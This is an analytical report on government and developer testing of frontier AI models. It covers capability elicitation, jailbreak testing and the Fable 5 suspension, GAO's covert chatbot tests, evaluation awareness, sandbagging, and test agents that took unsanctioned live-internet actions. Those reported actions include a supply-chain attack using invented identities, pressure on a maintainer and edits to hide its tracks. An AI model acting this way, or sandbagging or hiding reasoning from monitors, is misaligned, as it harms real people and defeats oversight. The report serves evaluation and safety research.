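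Testers have no known way to tell when they have drawn out a model's full capabilities. The British institute wrote that it didn't have time to assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities, and it had tried only one type of agent software. After a model's release, thousands of users have months to find a type that works better.

Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. If testers keep adjusting their prompts until the model solves a certain set of tasks, the prompts may work only for those tasks. Both institutes therefore adjusted their prompts on a separate development set before running the scored tasks. A test result is also a lower bound only for the kind of task tested. If a model takes over an undefended network, the result doesn't show how well it would do against a network with defenders.

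### How much computing the test allows

An agent can often do better with more time to think, try things and correct its mistakes. This uses tokens, which cost money, so testers usually end an attempt after a fixed number. UK AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, shows how much the result depends on this limit. For about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens. Some tasks needed as many as 50 million.

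The institute also measured time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this rose from about two hours to about 14 hours when the testers raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million.

A low token limit affects the longest tasks most. According to the briefing, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens. Testers using a lower limit would have wrongly concluded that no model could take over the network.

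Low token limits can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the institute estimated that the time horizon grew about 60% faster at the higher limit. The Decoder puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

Extra computing doesn't help with every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, all the models stopped improving within the usual limit. The institute suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. A model advising someone on a laboratory procedure gets no such feedback until the person reports back.

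The British institute still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons so that it can compare new models with old ones. But it now also tests models at several limits and reports the results as a curve. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound. If it has flattened, the testers can say with more confidence that more computing wouldn't have changed the result, at least with the same software.

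*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), by UK AISI with the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of an attempt with a 50-million-token limit at about $10. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would then cost about $10,000, which a government can easily afford. Cost is more of a problem when testers want to rule out a rare success.

### Rare successes

A model that fails a task ten times in a row might still have a true success rate of one in five. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. So at 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%.

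The next table shows what testers and attackers could expect at several true success rates.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that a tester sees no success in 10 attempts | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 10% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 10% | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| 26% | 5% | Almost 100% |

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will probably fail all ten attempts in a test and look harmless, but someone who makes 100 attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once. In the o1 test, for example, the model solved one cryptography challenge in only one of its ten attempts, and no other model solved it. If o1's true success rate on that challenge was 10%, a repeat of the test would have had about a one in three chance of recording no successes.

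Testers need about 300 attempts, all of them failures, to show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate on a task is below 1%. At $10 an attempt, that costs $3,000 for one task and $300,000 for 100 tasks. Testers can reduce the cost by concentrating on the few tasks that matter most, or by checking whether failed attempts came close to succeeding.

These figures are correct only if the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If a model gets something wrong about how a program works, it may repeat the mistake in every attempt. The attacker's chance of at least one success would then be lower than 63%, even with the same average success rate. But an attacker could make repeated mistakes less likely by changing the prompt or the tools between attempts.

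The attacker also has to be able to try again without much time or expense. This is often true of hacking, where an attacker soon finds out whether an attempt has worked. In biology, each attempt may take days and use up materials, and the reason for a failure may be unclear. A 1% success rate is therefore more worrying for a computer attack than for a laboratory procedure, although a single biological success could do more harm.

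### From a score to a threshold

Judging whether a test score indicates danger requires deciding how much capability is too much. Companies and governments do this by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability that should trigger a certain response. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for models that can help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI links this ability to a higher risk of terrorism by groups without state backing, and requires security controls and strong safeguards before it deploys such a model.

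The British institute tries to work backwards from the harm. It maps the steps someone would have to take to cause it, looks for the barriers that currently stop most people, and designs tests of whether a model would remove one of them. Ideally, the testers decide beforehand which results would cross the threshold, because it's much easier to find reasons to dismiss a high score once a launch date is near. Outsiders can't check whether the American agencies did this for their classified cyber benchmark.

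The biology results show why it's difficult to choose the right test. A threshold based on exam questions might have classed the models in Hong and colleagues' trial as dangerous, while one based on the trial's main result wouldn't have. Neither threshold would be good enough alone, because the exam doesn't test laboratory work and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Given the high exam score, it would be sensible to do more testing, perhaps with temporary safeguards, and not to treat the trial as proof that the models are harmless.

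Even with the right test, it can be hard to tell which side of a threshold a model is on. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that finished "The Last Ones" in at least half of its attempts, Mythos Preview would have been below the threshold in April, with 3 successes in 10, and above it in May, with 6. But the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for the April result and 26% to 88% for the May one, so the true rate could have been above or below half in either month. The improvement was probably real, since the newer checkpoint also completed the second range, but ten attempts per checkpoint on one range were too few to establish it.

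A more cautious rule would require safeguards unless the testers could show that the model was below the threshold. With ten attempts and a threshold of half, the model could succeed at most once and still avoid the safeguards, so the April checkpoint would have needed them too. The choice between these rules is only partly technical, because it determines who benefits when the evidence is unclear. The first rule favours the developer, while the more cautious one favours the public but would cause some unnecessary delays and restrictions.

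Staying below every threshold doesn't show that a model is safe. Both 2024 reports warn readers not to take the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate for release. One reason is that the tests covered only part of the danger. The British tests of o1 didn't cover social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Only two of the tasks required the skills of a cybersecurity expert, and none required those of a state-backed team. In biology, the published American tests measured help with ordinary research and left out knowledge of weapons.

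Test results also go out of date. The version that customers get may be more capable than the one tested, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview show. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, and a test of the original won't show what the modified version can do. Even if the weights stay the same, a model can become more dangerous when computing gets cheaper or someone writes better software for it. The March study with Irregular describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, the model would fall above or below it depending on how much an attacker could spend.

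Testers can allow for some of this by setting the threshold well below the level they fear. The British institute also breaks hard tasks into smaller parts and gives credit for partial solutions, so it can detect when a model is approaching a threshold. If a model regularly completes 28 of the 32 steps needed to take over the network, its developer would be unwise to wait for the next version before strengthening the safeguards, even though the model has never completed the takeover.

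## How safeguards are tested, and what happens when they fail after release

Capability tests measure what a model can do with its refusals and filters removed. In a safeguard test, testers leave those protections in place and try to get dangerous help anyway, as a criminal with an account would.

### What a safeguard test measures

Testers usually start with a list of requests that the model should refuse. They make each request plainly, then look for a jailbreak that gets an answer. With enough time, someone can get almost any model to answer some forbidden question, so testers need to report more than whether they succeeded. They record how many hours, how much skill and how many blocked attempts the jailbreak took, how many different requests it works on, and whether it works again in a new conversation or for another person.

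A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole class of dangerous requests. Suppose testers have a list of 50 dangerous requests about biology. A jailbreak that gets answers to 45 of them would serve an attacker throughout a long project, whereas an attacker whose jailbreak gets answers to only two would have to find a new one at almost every step. Some people use the term more broadly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on national security, also counts techniques that work across unrelated subjects, such as hacking and chemical weapons.

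Testers also have to check the answers, because a jailbroken model may comply but give a vague or wrong answer. Comparing its answers with those of a reduced-safeguard version helps testers judge how much of the blocked help the jailbreak recovered.

### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

Testers who find no universal jailbreak may have run out of time. Suppose people looking for one succeed on average once every 2,000 hours. Five testers who each spend 40 hours on the model, 200 hours in total, have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If 1,000 people each try for 20 hours after the launch, the chance that all of them fail is less than 1 in 20,000. One success may be enough, since the person who finds the jailbreak can share it.

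This calculation treats every hour as equally productive, which favours the defenders. According to CNAS, by January 2026 nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours of attack and 198,000 attempts. The next month, Britain's AI Security Institute introduced a stronger automated method of searching for jailbreaks. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. That was another company's model, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's defences would have failed too. But long testing without a universal jailbreak is reassuring only about the methods used in that testing.

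Government testers have some advantages over attackers. Developers may show them how the filters work and promise not to close their accounts, while an outsider has to guess and may be banned after a few suspicious requests, so a jailbreak that takes a government team two days could take a criminal much longer. The best public evidence about this comes from two reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025.

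### Flaws that government testers helped to repair

The first joint test by the American and British government bodies, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, included jailbreaks. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model gave "answers that should have been prevented". By 2025, the two bodies were attacking safeguards while the developers were still building them.

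Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their launch. The testers had versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy one and then adapt it to harder ones. They found a universal jailbreak that exposed a general weakness in the design. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because a patch for that one attack would have left the system open to similar attacks.

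The British institute began a similar collaboration with OpenAI in May 2025, on safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. This continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the flaws it found were in the product's configuration and let dangerous content in or out without triggering any moderation, so testers who examined only the model's answers would have missed them.

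By the end, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks that evaded the whole system, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests, but a real attacker would probably have lost the account for setting off so many alarms before finishing. This is a good result because it shows that an attack had become harder to carry out and easier to notice.

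The American centre, then called CAISI, made its best-known find that same summer. It discovered two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a browser and other software for its user. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

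CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was only partly a success of pre-release testing, though people sometimes cite it as one. The team had early access and used it to learn how the system was built, but attacked the product after its release. The early access helped because the testers already understood the system when they began the attack.

These details come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the centre's work led to concrete improvements, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its testers had tools and information that the public lacks. Both pages refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. Outsiders therefore know that testers found flaws and developers fixed them, but can't judge how many flaws remained.

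### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that filter inputs and outputs for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects a problem, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average.

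Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Someone who bypasses the classifier might therefore get only a harmless answer, such as one to a security engineer's routine question. Anthropic made the margin larger than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate honest users.

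The AI Security Institute tested these safeguards before the launch. According to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's published document about the model, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the institute's early progress toward a universal jailbreak. The company also said an outside bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

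It's less clear whether the American centre tested Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic wrote afterwards that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and their replacements, but gave no dates. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary review, only a week before the launch. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several people who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that it would treat this release as the order's first test case.

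Anthropic went ahead with the launch after at least one government body had found a serious weakness in the safeguards and told the company about it. Anthropic could defend the decision by citing its other protections, such as monitoring for patterns of misuse. But the institute had made more progress in days than bug bounty participants had in 1,000 hours, and the company had good reason to expect that others would find weaknesses too.

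### The Amazon report and the suspension

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The researchers' report reached the government. On Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

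The department used export controls, the rules that restrict which goods and technologies foreigners may obtain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, describes this as the first known use of such powers on a particular frontier model. The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

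The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the directive. An unnamed senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in how it responded to the problem, not in its decision to release the model. Officials told FOX Business that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to the company said that the government gave no details in its first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

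The administration and Anthropic also disagree about the jailbreak. FOX Business, reporting the administration's account, said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic called it a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later repeated the exercise with eight other models. It found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight could write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

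The public evidence on the jailbreak favours Anthropic. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also found it odd that the government had acted over abilities that "by all accounts" were not cutting-edge. More than 100 security specialists, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the government to withdraw the directive. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away could hurt defenders more than attackers. The administration has not published evidence that anyone unlocked the model's full abilities.

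Officials still had a reason to worry about the next jailbreak. The Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) relayed an official's account of a joint exercise in which Mythos found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours. The official added that this didn't mean Mythos could have exploited them in that time. If someone had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, anyone with an account might have had similar help. The Amazon report showed that determined people were getting past the classifiers in the first week, though it didn't show that anyone had found a universal jailbreak.

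### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

The government and Anthropic had no common measure of how severe a jailbreak was, which was part of the trouble. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. The combined scores place the jailbreak on one of five levels. Assessors may raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, but they may not lower it.

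If a jailbreak gives the attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, it gets the lowest severity level and isn't scored further. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that led a model to the same finding today would score zero, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

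By this measure, the Amazon finding would probably rank at or near the bottom. Anthropic had an interest in that result, because it had just lost its newest product for almost three weeks. But while the models were still offline, CNAS, a think tank, had proposed a similar scale, also based partly on whether the help was already available elsewhere. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would assess each reported jailbreak by reproducing it and trying it on other companies' models. Their assessment would be more credible than a developer's judgement of its own product, if the agencies had enough staff to do it quickly.

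### The return of Fable 5

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also says CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", though Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's opinion.

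The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, and users had already complained about the original safeguards. The change made Fable 5 less useful for defending software. That may have been worth it to get the model back, but it does little to hinder attackers, who can get the blocked help from other models.

Anthropic accompanied the return with several promises to the American government:

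- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, designated agencies will get earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's engineers will work alongside the testers.
- When the company learns of a significant jailbreak, it will notify the government quickly and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- Anthropic will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and will help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

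It also opened a programme for people to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it would watch the main reporting channels around the clock. None of these promises is legally binding, and they don't extend to Britain. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the AI Security Institute, whose testers had made such quick progress against Fable 5, test Mythos 5.1 before release.

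The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Only four weeks earlier, the executive order had disclaimed any power to approve models. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the model's return but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of making policy case by case.

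### The covert tests of four chatbots

In the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was preparing Fable 5, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. The GAO, which investigates for Congress, published the results on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, had requested the investigation.

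The investigators chose the four platforms because they were the most widely used. According to MeriTalk (2026), they randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. They used the consumer versions available at the time, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The published report omits the prompts and which platform produced which plan.

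Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, deleted information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past them every time and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They then checked the plans with experts and site visits, and judged the plans "largely viable". Associated Press' *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) described some mistakes, including misplaced roads on a map and overlooked walls.

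Safeguards sometimes worked too late. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that two others removed parts of the conversations, after the investigators had already read the answers, but GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, so it was unclear how much the AI had added. OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, who had used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and said the model generally refused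 more often and offered safer alternatives, but GAO did not verify this.

One company told GAO that about a third of the responses to more than 300 prompts were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user toward something safer. In an interview quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they were after. His reply is convincing as far as the safeguards are concerned, because an average refusal rate matters little to someone who can keep asking and needs only a few answers.

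GAO accepted several of the other criticisms, agreeing that the tests captured one moment, were too few for statistical significance, and couldn't show which platform was safest. It also agreed that a controlled comparison with other sources would be useful, but said this was outside the scope of its work. GAO didn't claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

Four successes in four attempts are still some evidence that the protections were weak. If investigators this skilled could beat only half of such platforms, they would have had a 1 in 16 chance of beating all four. The results are much weaker evidence of danger, because GAO had no comparison group with which to measure uplift, and some of the information may have been easy to find elsewhere. The scenarios also lay mostly outside the cyber, biological and chemical risks that government bodies concentrate on when testing models before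 release, so a model could do well in those tests and still help someone plan a conventional bombing.

### Why a closed model can be repaired

Customers used these models only through the developers' services, so OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent in a day, and Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and then change it for every user at once. When Anthropic added its new classifier, people who had learned Amazon's technique could no longer use the old version.

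When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the model also stopped working in other companies' products, which had been sending their requests to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to search their software for such connections and to prepare a substitute. Because this kind of model is easy to withdraw, honest customers may lose a tool they depend on without warning.

These powers can be used only after someone notices the flaw and tells the developer. Amazon reported what it had found, but a criminal would have kept quiet. If the model has already given an attacker working code or instructions, repairing the flaw or closing the account only prevents further help. A government order also binds only the companies under that government's authority. The directive of 12 June removed Fable 5 from the market but did not remove Kimi K2.7, which, by Anthropic's account, could do everything in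 Amazon's report.

Despite these limits, Anthropic could fix a missed flaw in Fable 5, which would have been impossible in a stolen copy of the weights. A stolen copy would also have lacked the classifiers that account for much of the difference between Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5.

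## When a model behaves differently under test

Tests of what a model does without being asked are harder to interpret than tests of its capability or safeguards, because the model's behaviour depends on the setting and it may recognise that the setting is artificial.

### Ability and tendency

Breaking into a simulated network once shows that a model can do it, but not how often it would break into a stranger's network when its user only wanted a bug fixed. That rate changes with the instructions, the tools, the difficulty of the task and how the model interprets its situation.

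OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released in September, shows that instructions alone can greatly change a model's behaviour. OpenAI gave its models office work in realistic email, sales and project software, with ambiguous requests that made mistakes likely. The older GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data, in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI added the policy that tells customers' agents when to stop and ask for approval, the figure fell to 8.0%. The weights were the same in both tests, so each figure reflects the instructions as well as the model.

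### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. A model may notice a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would, so evaluation awareness does not imply sandbagging, though the two are easy to confuse.

Agents can learn a surprising amount about where they are running. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent did this despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

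Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having a second model read its written reasoning and count the runs in which that reasoning mentions a test. This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down, and it can't show whether a remark about testing changed what the model did next.

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this count rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. That result comes from one experiment and can't replace measurements of later models. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from two quite different settings. OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff's past work, while Apollo put the model in six artificial situations designed to reveal deception or sabotage.

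| Model | Setting | Runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's situations, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's situations, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's situations, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

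Models mentioned being tested 0.76% of the time in the original, real coding work, so some of these remarks are false alarms. Still, Astra had the higher rate in both comparisons.

Awareness on this scale makes good results weaker evidence. In one of Apollo's situations, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Apollo had only three days for its tests and Astra so often remarked that it was being tested.

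OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness in its coding tasks. Across all tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though Astra might still have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so.

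A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to its thinking. OpenAI measured how often its models could follow instructions to change their reasoning. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded about 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about 16% and GPT-5.5 less than 2%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI considers this ability undesirable because a model that can control its reasoning can keep things out of it. If a future model mentions tests less often, its developer will have to work out whether it notices them less or just writes about them less.

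OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that without a change of course, future versions will always be aware of tests. The evidence doesn't yet support a claim that strong, but planning tests as if he is wrong would be unwise.

### Underperforming on purpose

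Sandbagging would undermine capability tests too, since testers could mistake deliberate underperformance for inability. UK AISI examined ten ways to detect it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an experiment with two teams. The red team prepared a set of models and trained some of them to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to identify those models.

A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least ten percentage points on at least one task, and the gain was repeatable and statistically significant. The red team could also design honest models to look suspicious, so the blue team couldn't win by accusing every model.

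The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the honest models. Training the models further on correct examples of a task was the best way to recover hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do can largely ignore this ambiguity, because the training reveals the ability either way, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether the model can be trusted.

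The red team had trained these models to underperform, so they didn't need to recognise a test or have a reason to fail it. The researchers call this an imperfect stand-in for strategic sandbagging and say it is probably too pessimistic about current systems. A current model might have to reason in writing about when to underperform, and a tester could read that reasoning.

When OpenAI told Astra to underperform strategically, the model could do so without setting off monitors designed to detect sandbagging. This doesn't establish that Astra underperforms without being told to.

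Unprompted sandbagging is very hard to confirm. In OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly worse than its predecessor on one group of tests and slightly better on another. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi thinks the most likely explanation is that the model sensed it was being tested and tried less hard. That is possible, but evaluators who use different tasks and software often get different results from the same model, and scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

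### The runs on the live internet

Some of the most important government evidence about model behaviour came from a capability test, a cyber evaluation run by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI alerted OpenAI about it in August 2026. In late July, the institute was comparing an established cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what followed.

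In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people build into their own. The agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. The agent also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

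On 28 July, three days after the activity began, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped every run within an hour. No agent had broken out of its sandbox, because internet access was already open. The institute found no resulting harm, but it wrote that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that human vigilance had stopped them.

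Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These rates are unreliable estimates of how likely each model is to take such actions, because the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and it left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

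The test itself contributed to the behaviour. In several runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks as the target and listed several systems as off limits, but it didn't specify how the agents could use the internet. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs an agent went outside the task even though it had the instructions it needed to solve it properly.

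The institute can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and the evidence from its early analysis was mixed. In four earlier incidents at Anthropic, the company's models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Believing that a target is fictional doesn't excuse a model's attack, because the model may be wrong and may be attacking real people.

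### The simulated supply-chain attacks

The institute then built a simulated test based on these events. In each run, an agent gets a difficult security challenge, learns that earlier attempts have failed and finds that internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models write the responses to all of its commands, so nothing reaches a real computer. The cyber classifiers are off, as they were in July.

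When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, the model carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed none, though in a smaller set of tests. Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

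OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before the institute's own account, gives a lower rate for Astra's attacks. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, a drop too large to be chance. The 12% and the institute's 29.2% shouldn't be treated as repeat measurements of the same thing.

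In a group of runs likely to produce an attack, Astra's reasoning considered the scope of the task every time, so the records don't suggest that it simply overlooked the limits. It also requested permission in 81% of cases, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Requesting permission is a good sign, but it gives no protection if the model goes ahead without a real answer.

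OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour ranked the two models the other way round, so which one looks safer depends on the test. The company took the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents were attempting when they attacked Hugging Face, and planted a second copy of each hidden text in a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

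Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thought the fall to almost zero suggested "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI had suppressed particular behaviours without removing their cause. OpenAI says in the card that it didn't build training exercises to match the planted-text test, and that it created some of its other tests only after training had finished. Astra did well on those too. That is reasonable evidence of a broader improvement, but the institute's result shows that the improvement didn't extend to a setting close to the July incident.

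### Do the tests provoke what they find?

Critics of such tests can blame the conditions for the behaviour. The testers switched off the protections, set a task that was impossible or nearly so, left a way around the restrictions and didn't forbid the agent to use it. AISI accepts that its design "enabled the behaviour" to some degree. A clearer sentence in the instructions also cut the number of attacks from 60 to 2, which fits the objection.

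This is a good reason not to apply the 29.2% to ordinary use. A ChatGPT customer who wants help with a spreadsheet creates none of those conditions, and the standard classifiers are meant to block any attack the model attempts, though classifiers that look for hacking wouldn't stop an agent from making an unauthorised purchase. The figure is more relevant where similar conditions occur, such as in a developer's research systems, a tester's laboratory or a security firm with approved access to a version that refuses less.

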